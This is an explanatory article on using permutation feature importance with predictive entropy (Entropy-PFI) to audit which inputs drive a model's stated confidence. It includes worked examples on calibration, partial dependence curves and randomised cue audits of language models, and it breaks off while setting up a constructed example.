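# Which inputs drive a language model's stated confidence: permutation importance for entropy as an audit method

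## Confidence, calibration, entropy and permutation importance

A large language model can answer a question and then, if asked, state how likely its answer is to be correct, such as 90%. An evaluator who has to judge whether other people can rely on the model may need to find out which parts of the input produced that number. In a medical question, it might come from a blood test result, which would be a good reason for confidence, or from a line mentioning that a senior doctor already agrees. A feature is any part of the input that an evaluator varies as a unit. A cue is a feature that should not affect the correct answer, such as the doctor's agreement.

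Statisticians have long had tools for finding the features that a model's accuracy depends on. *Model-agnostic variable importance for predictive uncertainty* (Wood, Papamarkou and colleagues, 2023) adapts those tools to a model's uncertainty by shuffling one feature across the test inputs and measuring how much the uncertainty rises. The method applies to models that output a probability for every possible outcome. A language model that states only "90%" provides much less information, which affects almost every step of an audit.

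### Predictive distributions and entropy

A model's predictive distribution for an input is the set of probabilities it assigns to every possible outcome. These probabilities add up to one. For example, a weather model's predictive distribution for tomorrow might be 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain. A model that outputs only "rain" doesn't provide a complete predictive distribution.

Predictive entropy reduces such a distribution to a single number for how uncertain it is:

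$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of outcome $c$, and entropy is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The calculation is short for a yes-or-no question.

| Probability of "yes" | Calculation | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −(0.50 ln 0.50 + 0.50 ln 0.50) | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | −(0.60 ln 0.60 + 0.40 ln 0.40) | 0.673 |
| 0.95 | −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) | 0.199 |

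The formula can be read as an average of surprises, where the surprise of an outcome is −ln *p*. This quantity is small for an outcome to which the model assigned a high probability and large for one to which it assigned a low probability. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, the surprise is 0.051 if the answer is yes and 2.996 if it is no. Weighting these values by the model's own probabilities gives an entropy of 0.199. When an evaluator knows the true outcome and takes −ln *p* for that outcome alone, the result is the negative log-likelihood, a standard measure of how badly a model predicted. Because entropy does not depend on the true outcome, an evaluator can compute it for questions that nobody can yet answer, but a low entropy is no evidence that the model is right.

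Equal changes in probability do not produce equal changes in entropy. Moving from 0.50 to 0.60 lowers entropy by 0.020 nats, whereas moving from 0.85 to 0.95 lowers it by 0.224, about eleven times as much. An audit based on entropy will therefore barely detect a cue that tips an undecided model slightly towards "yes". Pavlovic (2025) points out in *Understanding Model Calibration* that entropy also does not depend on which outcome has which probability. If a change to the input turns 95% "yes" into 95% "no", the answer reverses but the entropy stays at 0.199 nats.

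Wood and colleagues note that much earlier work divides uncertainty into an epistemic part, which comes from limited data and the limits of the model, and an aleatoric part, which is inherent in the observed system and would not shrink with more data.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

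$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence in its answer. This is a condition on collections of answers. A single wrong answer at 90% shows almost nothing about calibration, because a calibrated model gets one in ten of those wrong.

In a finite test few answers may share exactly the same confidence, so evaluators sort answers into bins. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

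$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

with $n_m$ of the $n$ answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_m$ their average confidence. Pavlovic works through nine inputs that a classifier labels as cat, dog or toad, using five bins of equal width. The two lowest bins are empty.

| Bin | Confidence of each answer | Share right | Average confidence | Gap |
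|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.51, 0.58 | 1 of 2 = 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 3 of 4 = 0.750 | 0.6875 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 | 2 of 3 = 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 |

The weighted average is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.200) / 9, or 0.104. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the classifier is overconfident.

That figure depends heavily on how the answers are binned. Sorting the same nine answers into ten bins changes it to 0.176, and moving the answer at exactly 0.70 from the bin below that boundary to the bin above changes it to 0.236, although the classifier is the same. Larger samples do not remove the problem. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists bins with few or no answers among the weaknesses of ECE. It also lists dependence on sample size, because ECE falls as the number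 of test answers grows even when a model's calibration stays fixed. An ECE from 200 answers therefore cannot be safely compared with one from 20,000. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, no estimator can guarantee accuracy from a finite sample without some assumption about the model or the data.

A more basic limitation of ECE is that a model can be well calibrated over a whole test set even if its confidence ignores all the evidence. Pavlovic shows that if seven of ten pictures are of cats, a model always outputting "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero. Yet nothing in any picture influences its confidence. ECE therefore cannot replace a test that varies the input.

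### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the oldest of the tools that Wood and colleagues adapted. Breiman introduced it in *Random Forests* (2001) to examine a model made of many decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree learns from a random part of the data. Breiman took the examples that a tree had not learned from, randomly reordered the values of one variable among them, and ran them through the tree again. He repeated this for every tree and every variable. A variable's score was the percentage by which the forest's error rate rose.

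The procedure works for any model that accepts inputs and returns predictions. In general form, with $f$ the model, $C$ a cost such as "1 if wrong, 0 if right", and $n$ test examples, the permutation importance of feature $j$ is

$$\text{PFI}(j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[C\big(y_i, f(x_{i,-j}, \tilde{x}_{ij})\big) - C\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde{x}_{ij}$ is the value that example $i$ receives in the shuffle and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for its other features, which keep their values.

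Suppose a model predicts whether customers will pay an invoice late. It predicts "late" for anyone who has paid late at least twice before and ignores the invoice amount.

| Customer | Invoice | Earlier late payments | After shuffling | Actual outcome | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0 | 3 | on time | on time | late (wrong) |
| B | 900 | 3 | 1 | late | late | on time (wrong) |
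| C | 650 | 1 | 0 | on time | on time | on time |
| D | 300 | 4 | 4 | late | late | late |

The error rate rises from 0 to 0.5, so the importance of earlier late payments in this shuffle is 0.5. Shuffling the invoice column would not change any predictions, so its importance is 0.

The result depends on the shuffle. Of the 24 possible orders of the four values, 4 leave every prediction right, 4 make every prediction wrong and 16 produce two errors. The average importance across all 24 is 0.5, but an evaluator who shuffled once could have got 0 or 1. The usual remedy is to shuffle each column several times and report the mean with its spread, as described in *Permutation feature importance*, a chapter in the manual of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library.

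Two of Breiman's examples show that permutation importance scores can be informative but can also mislead. In the first, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from 16 of their votes. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate, and a forest that used only that vote had an error of 4.3%, about the same as one that used all 16. In the second, on diabetes, variable 2 had the highest score and variable 8 the next highest. A forest with variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, compared with 23.1% when all the variables were used. Breiman attributes this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. A high score therefore need not mean that a feature contributes anything the others lack. Overlap can also lower scores. According to scikit-learn's documentation, if two features carry the same information,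 a model can still use one while the other is shuffled, so both may look unimportant.

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) divide the model's expected loss with the feature scrambled by its expected loss without scrambling, instead of taking the difference. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the loss does not change. They call this ratio "model reliance", which is also the better name for an audit. They chose it because they study how much a prediction model relies on a feature, and because "importance" has several other uses in statistics.

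### Partial dependence and individual curves

An importance score gives no indication of which values of a feature raise the output and which lower it. Partial dependence plots do. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced them for models built from many small trees and noted that they suit any "black box" method. To draw one, set the feature to some value $v$ in every example, leave the other features alone, and average the model's outputs. Then move to the next value:

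$$\text{PDP}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_{i,-j}, v)$$

For the invoice model, this would mean setting the number of earlier late payments to zero for all four customers, then to one, then to two, and so on. The average prediction would jump when the number reached two.

Friedman deliberately averaged over all the examples, not only those that really have the value $v$. Suppose customers with many late payments also tend to have large invoices, and a model uses both. An average over just those customers would attribute to late payments some of the effect of the invoices. Friedman's average avoids this, but both it and shuffling require the model to process combinations of features that may never occur together. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, warn that a model's outputs for such combinations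 can be misleading, since it learned from few or no examples like them.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. Friedman showed that the partial dependence plot fully describes a feature's effect when that effect adds to, or multiplies, the effect of the other features. It may describe very little when features interact in other ways. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome rose with a variable $X_2$ at a slope of 5 when a third variable was positive or zero, and fell at the same rate when it was negative. They fitted a model, and its partial dependence plot for $X_2$ was nearly flat, as if $X_2$ did not matter.

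Their remedy was to leave out the averaging. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve follows one example as the feature changes:

$$\text{ICE}_j^{(i)}(v) = f(x_{i,-j}, v)$$

The partial dependence plot is the mean of these curves. In the simulation, the individual curves clearly rose for some observations and fell for others. Confidence could behave the same way. If a feature made a model more confident on half of the questions and less confident on the other half, the average would be flat, and an evaluator who looked only at the average would report that the feature had no effect.

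### What the scores describe

All three methods measure what a model relies on, not what causes the outcome. The invoice model relies on earlier late payments, because its predictions changed when the evaluator changed that column. Shuffling the model's inputs cannot show whether past late payments cause future ones. A score for one model also does not carry over to another. Fisher and colleagues stress that many models may predict almost equally well while relying on quite different features.

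Even as a description of the model, an importance score covers only the quantity the evaluator chose to measure. Molnar and colleagues fitted a model to 20 features of pure noise, with a target unrelated to any of them. On fresh test data, permutation importance correctly showed that none of the 20 improved accuracy. But a score based on Shapley values (a feature's average contribution over all the sets of other features it could be added to) showed that the model's predictions moved with the noise. The main reason to measure uncertainty directly is that a cue may strongly affect a model's confidence without changing its accuracy, and an accuracy-based score can then miss it.

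### Three things called a language model's confidence

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 27 methods of estimating a language model's confidence into three families, which measure different things.

Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the next word piece, or token, given everything before it. An answer usually has several tokens, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several conventions in use for combining their probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their product is 0.68, their mean is 0.88 and the largest is 0.95. All of these depend on the exact wording, so a correct answer with five natural phrasings may have a low probability in each of them. The method also requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which the developer of a closed model may withhold.

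Measuring agreement among repeated answers requires only the text of the answers. The evaluator asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its word choice, and counts how often each answer appears. If 14 out of 20 answers are "yes", the agreement is 70%. For open questions, the evaluator also needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that groups answers by meaning and then computes entropy over the groups. High agreement shows that the model's answer is stable, but that answer may still be wrong every time.

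Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains that confidence in most of machine learning is a figure extracted from a model's calculations, but a language model can also write "61%" or "I'm not sure" as part of its text. The way the model generates this text does not force the stated confidence to match either the token probabilities or the level of agreement.

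Papers do not always use labels that keep the three apart, so an evaluator who compares results from two papers has to check the formula behind each label. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), "token probability" is computed from the probabilities of the ten digits at the point where the model writes its confidence. If the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.6, the digit 8 a probability of 0.3 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.1, the measure is the weighted average, 0.83, although the text would most likely read 0.9. "Self-consistency" in the same paper is the average stated confidence within the largest group of matching answers, not the size of that group.

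Calibration applies to all three, since it requires only a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong. Entropy requires the full probability distribution over answers. A stated 90% does not specify how the other 10% is divided among the remaining answers, so computing predictive entropy from it requires a further assumption unless the question has exactly two possible answers.

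## Computing the importance of a feature for a model's entropy

Every model that Wood and colleagues tested outputs a predictive distribution, which is a probability for each class in the classification tasks and a Gaussian over the possible values in the regression tasks. The entropy of each prediction can therefore be computed directly from the output. Their score, Entropy-PFI, is permutation importance with entropy in place of the loss.

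### Two scores from one shuffle

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model assigns to outcome $y$ given input $x$, and $H_q(x)$ the entropy of that distribution. With the notation of the previous section, in which $\tilde{x}_{ij}$ is the value that example $i$ receives in the shuffle,

$$\text{Entropy-PFI}(j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[H_q(x_{i,-j}, \tilde{x}_{ij}) - H_q(x_i)\Big]$$

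A positive score means that the model was, on average, less certain with the shuffled values than with the real ones. The true outcomes $y_i$ do not appear in the formula. They do appear in the companion score, Likelihood-PFI, which measures how much worse the model predicts after the same shuffle:

$$\text{Likelihood-PFI}(j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ln q(y_i \mid x_i) - \ln q(y_i \mid x_{i,-j}, \tilde{x}_{ij})\Big]$$

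The log-likelihood on the unshuffled data comes first in the subtraction because the loss is the negative log-likelihood. The formula is therefore still the loss after shuffling minus the loss before.

An evaluator can compute both scores in one pass:

1. Run the model on all *n* test inputs. Record the entropy of each prediction and, where the true outcome is known, its negative log-likelihood.
2. Shuffle the values of feature *j* across the test inputs. Leave the other features and the true outcomes where they are.
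3. Run the model on the altered inputs and record the same two numbers.
4. Subtract the numbers from step 1 and average over the inputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles and report the mean and the spread.
6. Restore the feature and move on to the next one.

Permutation importance doesn't require retraining the model, but it requires running it many times. With 1,000 test inputs, 20 features and 10 shuffles per feature, the model runs 201,000 times, including once on each unshuffled input. This takes very little compute for a small statistical model but a lot for a large language model.

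Suppose a clinic's model receives a blood test and a scan, each positive or negative. It gives disease a probability of 0.95 if both are positive, 0.05 if both are negative and 0.50 if they disagree. In the test set, the two results always agree. One shuffle of the scan column swaps the scans of patients A and C.

| Patient | Blood test | Scan | Scan after shuffle | Outcome | Entropy before | Entropy after | Neg. log-likelihood before | Neg. log-likelihood after |
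|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | − | disease | 0.199 | 0.693 | 0.051 | 0.693 |
| B | + | + | + | disease | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| C | − | − | + | healthy | 0.199 | 0.693 | 0.051 | 0.693 |
| D | − | − | − | healthy | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The scan's Entropy-PFI in this shuffle is 0.247 nats and its Likelihood-PFI is 0.321. Over many shuffles, the blood test's averages would match the scan's, because the model treats the two alike.

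### When the score is zero

Wood and colleagues prove three propositions about Entropy-PFI, and all three give conditions under which it is zero. They are easier to follow once the score is written as a difference between two averages of the same function:

$$\text{Entropy-PFI}(j) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H_q(X_{-j}, \tilde{X}_j)\big]}_{\text{inputs after shuffling}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H_q(X_{-j}, X_j)\big]}_{\text{real inputs}}$$

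The model is the same in both terms. Only the population of inputs differs.

**Proposition 1: the score is zero if feature *j* is independent of the other features.** Shuffling feature *j* doesn't change how common each of its values is, and it leaves the other features unchanged. It only makes the pairing between feature *j* and the other features random. If that pairing was already random, the shuffled population is the same as the real one. The function then has the same average over both populations, so the score, which is the difference between those averages, is zero.

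In the clinic, this would happen if all four combinations of blood test and scan were equally common. Half the patients would have conflicting results both before and after the shuffle, so the average entropy would stay at 0.446 nats. The scan would still matter a great deal to individual patients. Entropy would rise by 0.495 nats for a patient whose scan changed from agreeing with the blood test to conflicting with it, and fall by as much for one whose scan changed the other way. Wood and colleagues note that the proposition rules out only a global effect on confidence, since local effects may exist and cancel. This seriously limits any audit that inserts a cue at random, because random insertion makes the cue independent of everything else.

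As with ordinary permutation importance, the result holds for the average over shuffles but not for each shuffle. With one patient for each of the four combinations, a single shuffle can give +0.247 or −0.247.

The proof does not apply to Likelihood-PFI. The true outcomes stay in place during the shuffle, so shuffling a feature that predicts the outcome breaks its connection to the outcome, even if the feature has no connection to the other features. If the patients in the four-combination clinic fell ill at exactly the rates the model gives, the scan would have a Likelihood-PFI of 0.331 and an Entropy-PFI of zero.

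**Proposition 2: both scores are zero if the model ignores the feature.** If feature *j* has no influence on the predictive distribution, replacing its value does not change the distribution. The entropy and the probability of the true outcome therefore stay the same for every input in every shuffle. In the previous case, the scores are zero because changes cancel. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by printing the change for each input, which is always zero when the model ignores the feature.

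**Proposition 3: the score is zero for every feature if the shuffle preserves the dependence between features.** Statisticians often recommend such a "conditional" shuffle because an ordinary one creates unrealistic combinations. It gives each example a replacement value that is typical given its other features. In the clinic, this would mean exchanging scans only among patients with the same blood test result. The replacement has the same joint distribution with the other features as the original value had, so the two populations are the same again and their averages are equal, however heavily the model uses the feature.

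The first and third propositions both rest on the fact that Entropy-PFI is zero whenever the shuffle leaves the population of inputs unchanged. The score measures only the effect of breaking up combinations of input values.

A feature's Entropy-PFI score is exactly zero if its effect on entropy simply adds to the effect of everything else, so that $H_q(x) = a(x_j) + b(x_{-j})$. Shuffling the feature reorders the values of $a$ without changing their average, and it leaves $b$ unchanged. This holds even if the feature is strongly correlated with others. A phrase that lowered the entropy of every answer by 0.1 nats would score zero, as would a feature that was the *only* thing a model used. Ranking features by Entropy-PFI therefore misses the simplest way a feature can drive a model's confidence.

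### Agreement with the other evidence

Wood and colleagues interpret Entropy-PFI as a measure of how far a feature's real value supports the conclusion the model would reach from the other features, not as such a ranking. If two features carry the same relevant information, the model is confident when they agree and less confident when a shuffle makes them disagree. Entropy-PFI is the difference between those two levels of confidence. Similarly, when a doctor has both a blood test and a scan, the second result adds confidence largely because it matches the first.

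They therefore recommend computing both scores. An Entropy-PFI of zero could mean either that the model ignores the feature or that the feature is informative but independent of the others, and only an informative feature can have a high Likelihood-PFI. They interpret the scores as follows.

| Likelihood-PFI | Entropy-PFI | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | The model does not use the feature |
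| High | Near zero | The feature is informative and independent of the others |
| High | High | The feature is informative and shares its information with others, so Likelihood-PFI probably understates how informative it is |
| Near zero | Slightly positive | The feature is uninformative but overlaps with another, and the model has picked up some chance pattern from them |

The first row has an exception when a model uses a feature that is unrelated both to the true outcome and to the other features. Shuffling such a feature leaves the joint population of inputs *and outcomes* unchanged, so Likelihood-PFI and Entropy-PFI are both zero. If a cue was assigned at random, an evaluator who sees two zeros therefore can't tell whether the model ignored the cue or changed its confidence in response to it.

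Two experiments with artificial data support the rest of the table. In the classification task, each example had ten features drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the first four added up to more than 2, the label was 1 with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. The other six features did not affect the label. Wood and colleagues used the original data and two altered versions, one with feature 10 replaced by a copy of the informative feature 1 and the other with it replaced by a copy of the uninformative feature 5. They trained on 3,750 examples and tested on 1,250. The model was a random forest of 500 trees whose output they calibrated on a fifth of the training data.

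In the original data, the four relevant features had similarly high Likelihood-PFI. Once feature 10 duplicated feature 1, the Likelihood-PFI of feature 1 dropped, because the forest could get the same information from the copy. Its Entropy-PFI rose, and features 1 and 10 scored above all the others on that measure. Together, the scores show that the forest was still using feature 1 and had a second source for the same information. An evaluator with only Likelihood-PFI would have concluded that feature 1 had become less important.

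The paper attributes the rise in entropy to unfamiliarity. Features 1 and 10 were always identical in training, so an example in which they differ is unlike any the forest was trained on. The rise may also have a simpler cause. Some trees use feature 1 and others use feature 10. When the two features conflict, the trees vote differently and their average moves towards 0.5, which raises the entropy without the forest having to detect that the combination is new.

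A model that had learned the true rule perfectly using only feature 1 would predict either 0.9 or 0.1 for every example. Both predictions have an entropy of 0.325 nats, so shuffling any feature would leave the entropy unchanged. The high scores of the duplicated features therefore depend on how this forest divided its reliance between two identical columns, and another accurate model might not produce them.

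In the third version, where feature 10 copied the useless feature 5, Likelihood-PFI did not change, but the Entropy-PFI of both features rose slightly above zero. Wood and colleagues suggest that the forest made some use of them because of accidental correlations in the training set. The effect was small compared with that of the informative pair, but it shows that a slightly positive score doesn't prove that a feature carries information about the outcome. Evaluators would benefit from including a few deliberately uninformative columns, some of them duplicated, to learn how large a score such features can get.

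The regression experiment used five features and the target

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + 0.9X_3^2 + X_4 + X_5 + \text{noise}$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ had a correlation of 0.8, $X_3$ and $X_4$ likewise, and $X_5$ was independent of the other four. The model was a Gaussian process, a method that predicts by interpolating between training examples and attaches a margin of error to each prediction. It learned from 500 examples, and another 500 served as the test set. $X_5$ stood out on Likelihood-PFI, since none of its information was available elsewhere, and its Entropy-PFI was negligible. The four correlated features showed the reverse: lower Likelihood-PFI than $X_5$ and higher Entropy-PFI. The squared term did not spoil the pattern for $X_3$ and $X_4$.

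Even the highest-scoring features changed entropy by only about 0.01 nats. For a Gaussian prediction, entropy is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so a rise of 0.01 nats means the spread $\sigma$ is about 1% wider. Entropy doesn't depend on the predicted value, so a feature could move the prediction from 10 to 1,000 without affecting entropy if $\sigma$ stayed the same.

Wood and colleagues then trained two more Gaussian processes on this data with different amounts of noise in the target. With less noise, the same shuffles raised entropy much more. They conclude that Entropy-PFI does not isolate epistemic uncertainty, because aleatoric uncertainty also affects it. The Gaussian formula suggests why. Suppose shuffling a feature adds 0.1 to a prediction's variance. If the noise contributes a variance of 2, entropy rises by 0.024 nats. If it contributes 0.2, entropy rises by 0.203 nats, more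 than eight times as much. A score of 0.02 on one task and 0.20 on another may therefore reflect the same effect on the model, so comparing the raw scores would be a mistake.

### Curves that show local effects

Because a zero score can hide opposite effects, Wood and colleagues also adapt partial dependence plots and individual curves. Both replace the model's output with its entropy:

$$\text{Entropy-PDP}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_q(x_{i,-j}, v) \qquad\qquad \text{Entropy-ICE}_j^{(i)}(v) = H_q(x_{i,-j}, v)$$

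Here $v$ is again the value to which the evaluator sets the feature. The likelihood versions replace entropy with the negative log-likelihood of the true outcome. They are easier to interpret, because a high point is a value at which the model predicts badly.

A high point on an entropy curve has two possible causes. The feature value may be associated with unpredictable outcomes, or setting the feature to that value may have created examples unlike any in the training data. The individual curves help distinguish these causes. All of them should rise at that point if the value is uninformative, but if the cause is extrapolation, the curves should stay lower for examples whose original values are in that region, because their feature combinations are natural.

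An artificial dataset illustrates the second cause. Its two features range from −2 to 2, but no training example has both features between −1.5 and 1.5, which leaves a hole in the middle of the data. By symmetry, permutation importance must rate the two features alike, and it doesn't reveal the hole. If feature 1 is set to zero for every example, those whose feature 2 is near zero land in the hole, where a suitable model should be very uncertain, while those whose feature 2 is close to 2 remain at the edge. The curves should therefore separate. The entropies in this experiment are negative, but only their differences matter. Negative entropies are normal for continuous outcomes. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an entropy of −0.884 nats.

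In one real dataset, a feature with an importance score near zero still had strong local effects on entropy. Wood and colleagues predicted the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, using a Gaussian process and a neural network with "dropout", which estimates uncertainty from how much the predictions vary when random parts of the network are disabled on repeated runs. Age mattered for Likelihood-PFI but hardly at all for Entropy-PFI. Yet the Entropy-PDP for age was far from flat, and the individual curves had different shapes depending on the other features. The plots cover a range from about 2.4 to 3.6 nats, an increase that corresponds to more than tripling the standard deviation of a Gaussian prediction.

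They also trained models to predict each feature from the others, to see how much the features overlapped. This is a sensible step in any audit because it measures dependence without relying on how the audited model reacts to a conflict.

For their classification example, Wood and colleagues used the same diabetes data in which Breiman had found variable 2 (blood glucose concentration) to be the most important and variable 8 (age) largely redundant. They trained a calibrated random forest and a neural network that keeps a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. For both models, Likelihood-PFI gave results much like Breiman's error rates. Glucose scored highest, and age and body mass also had substantial scores.

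Unlike a ranking, the glucose curves show how entropy changes with the feature's value. Entropy was low at low glucose values, then rose to a peak at about 150. This is plausibly because, in the training data, very low and very high glucose values strongly indicate whether someone has diabetes, while people with and without the disease are both common between roughly 100 and 170. The models were thus least certain where glucose was ambiguous, as an evaluator would want.

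The likelihood curves differed by outcome, with the loss falling as glucose rose for people with diabetes and rising for people without it. The entropy curves for body mass also differed by outcome, and the models tended to be more uncertain when a person with diabetes was given an artificially low body mass. The training set may contain few people with diabetes and such a low body mass, in which case the curve passes through invented patients. This effect did not appear in the Entropy-PDP, which averages over everyone. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* obtains results for individual cases in another way, by using Shapley values to divide the entropy of a single output among the features.

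### Models that stay confident when features conflict

Shuffling correlated features forces a model to extrapolate, which Hooker and colleagues, among others, regard as a general flaw of permutation methods. Wood and colleagues argue that extrapolation does less harm when measuring entropy, for two reasons. Entropy-PFI is meant to find where shared information raises confidence, so the shuffle has to break up that information. And a model that represents its own uncertainty properly ought to become less certain on unfamiliar inputs, so a rise in entropy there is a sign of a desirable property rather than an artefact.

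The reply depends on the model becoming less certain. This is almost guaranteed for the Gaussian processes in their experiments, because the margin of error widens with distance from the training examples, but it isn't guaranteed for many other models. A logistic regression on two features, with $q(\text{yes}) = 1/(1 + e^{-(x_1 + x_2)})$, is a counterexample. Suppose half of the real examples are (2, −2) and half are (−2, 2), so the model gives 0.5 for all of them. Shuffling creates new examples at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), for which the model gives 0.98 and 0.02. Average entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.392 nats, so the score is −0.302. Wood and colleagues would expect a score of zero or more, since shuffling usually moves examples away from the training data.

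This can mislead in the clinic example. The four models below behave identically on real patients, whose blood tests and scans always agree. They differ only when a shuffle pairs a positive blood test with a negative scan, or the reverse. The scores use the same exchange between patients A and C as before.

| When the results conflict, the model | Probability of disease for blood +, scan − | Entropy-PFI of the scan | Likelihood-PFI of the scan |
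|---|---|---|---|
| becomes uncertain | 0.50 | 0.247 | 0.321 |
| follows the blood test | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| follows the scan with its usual confidence | 0.05 | 0 | 1.472 |
| follows the scan with more confidence | 0.01 | −0.071 | 2.277 |

The model in the third row depends completely on the scan, and for that feature its Entropy-PFI is zero and its Likelihood-PFI is high. Under the joint interpretation, this combination identifies a feature that is informative and independent of the others, but in this test set the scan and the blood test are perfectly correlated. Wood and colleagues propose using a low Entropy-PFI to identify features that are probably independent, whose ordinary importance scores an evaluator can then trust. If the model is overconfident, this would lead the evaluator to trust scores produced when the model was extrapolating without showing uncertainty. Wood and colleagues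 acknowledge that the method does not fully remove the problems Hooker and colleagues raised, and that its results need careful interpretation.

An importance of zero is therefore informative about dependence only if the evaluator has separate evidence that the model's entropy rises on conflicting inputs. The evaluator can get this evidence by building some obvious conflicts by hand and measuring the model's entropy on them. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* compares many uncertainty measures across a broad set of tasks and reports limitations of the epistemic ones on data that differ from the training data. Predictive entropy combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so the finding does not transfer directly, but it makes it hard to assume that unfamiliar inputs will reliably produce high entropy.

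The method does not supply the missing guarantee for a language model. If the model's entropy doesn't rise when a lab result contradicts a patient's history, the model may have ignored the lab result or followed it without becoming less certain. Those are very different findings about a medical system, and telling them apart requires the model's answers as well as its entropies.

### An application in metal forming

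Wollschlaeger, Haddad and Heger later applied the score to factory data in *Uncertainty-Aware Feature Importance in Deep-Drawing Using Entropy-PFI on Production Data* (2026). They studied deep drawing, which forms sheet metal into hollow parts by pulling it into a die, and fitted a Gaussian process with 19 input features to more than 46,000 production cycles. After a baseline analysis, they examined how the score responded to removing inputs (ablation), adding noise and adding correlation between inputs. They also compared it with ordinary permutation importance and with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

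They found that Entropy-PFI represented the features' contributions to predictive uncertainty more faithfully than the alternatives did. It identified the critical process signals and detected noise and calibration drift. Calibration drift here means that a sensor's readings gradually become inaccurate, and is unrelated to calibrated confidence. They recommend using Entropy-PFI to guide the monitoring, calibration and placement of sensors.

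The tests with added noise and correlation are the most useful part for auditors of other models. The correct importance of a feature is rarely known in real data, but an evaluator who has put a known fault into one input knows what a good score should show. The comparison with other methods is less impressive than it sounds. Standard permutation importance is normally applied to a model's errors and SHAP to its predictions, so a score computed from entropy has an obvious advantage at explaining entropy. The choice of model also favours the method, because a Gaussian process is the kind of model that becomes more uncertain on unfamiliar combinations of inputs.

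Wollschlaeger and colleagues also report that Entropy-PFI distinguished harmful redundancy among correlated signals from redundancy that makes the process more robust. The propositions above imply that a high score for two correlated sensors means the model becomes less certain when they disagree. Whether having both sensors makes the process more robust depends on whether they can fail together, as two sensors on one faulty cable would. An engineer has to examine the machine to find that out.

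## Choosing a score when test inputs are randomised

Evaluators usually test whether a cue affects a language model by assigning it to test inputs at random. If a line saying that a senior doctor agrees appeared mostly on easy questions, the model would be more confident on questions with the line, and the evaluator could not tell whether the line or the easiness was responsible. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which audits language models' decisions in areas such as hiring, contains a real case. Two changes in the wording of the instructions seemed to alter how models treated racial groups, but the applications shown for each group differed in quality. When every application had the same quota of each group, the estimated effects were +0.01 and −0.01, with intervals that included zero.

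In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve language models to recommend one of five invented hotels. They independently randomised every hotel attribute they studied, including guest rating, price and position in the list. A top rating raised the chance of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0.

This design could reasonably be used to study confidence, but the expected Entropy-PFI score would then be zero for every cue, however strongly the cue affected the model's confidence. This follows from Wood and colleagues' first proposition, because random assignment makes each cue independent of the other features.

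### A strong cue with a score of zero

In a constructed example, a model answers yes-or-no questions and states a probability of 0.60 for its answer, or 0.95 if the prompt includes the line about the senior doctor. The evaluator puts the line into a random half of the inputs. With only two possible answers, the stated probability determines the whole distribution, so the entropy is 0.673 nats without the line and 0.199 nats with it. The mean entropy across the inputs is 0.436 nats.

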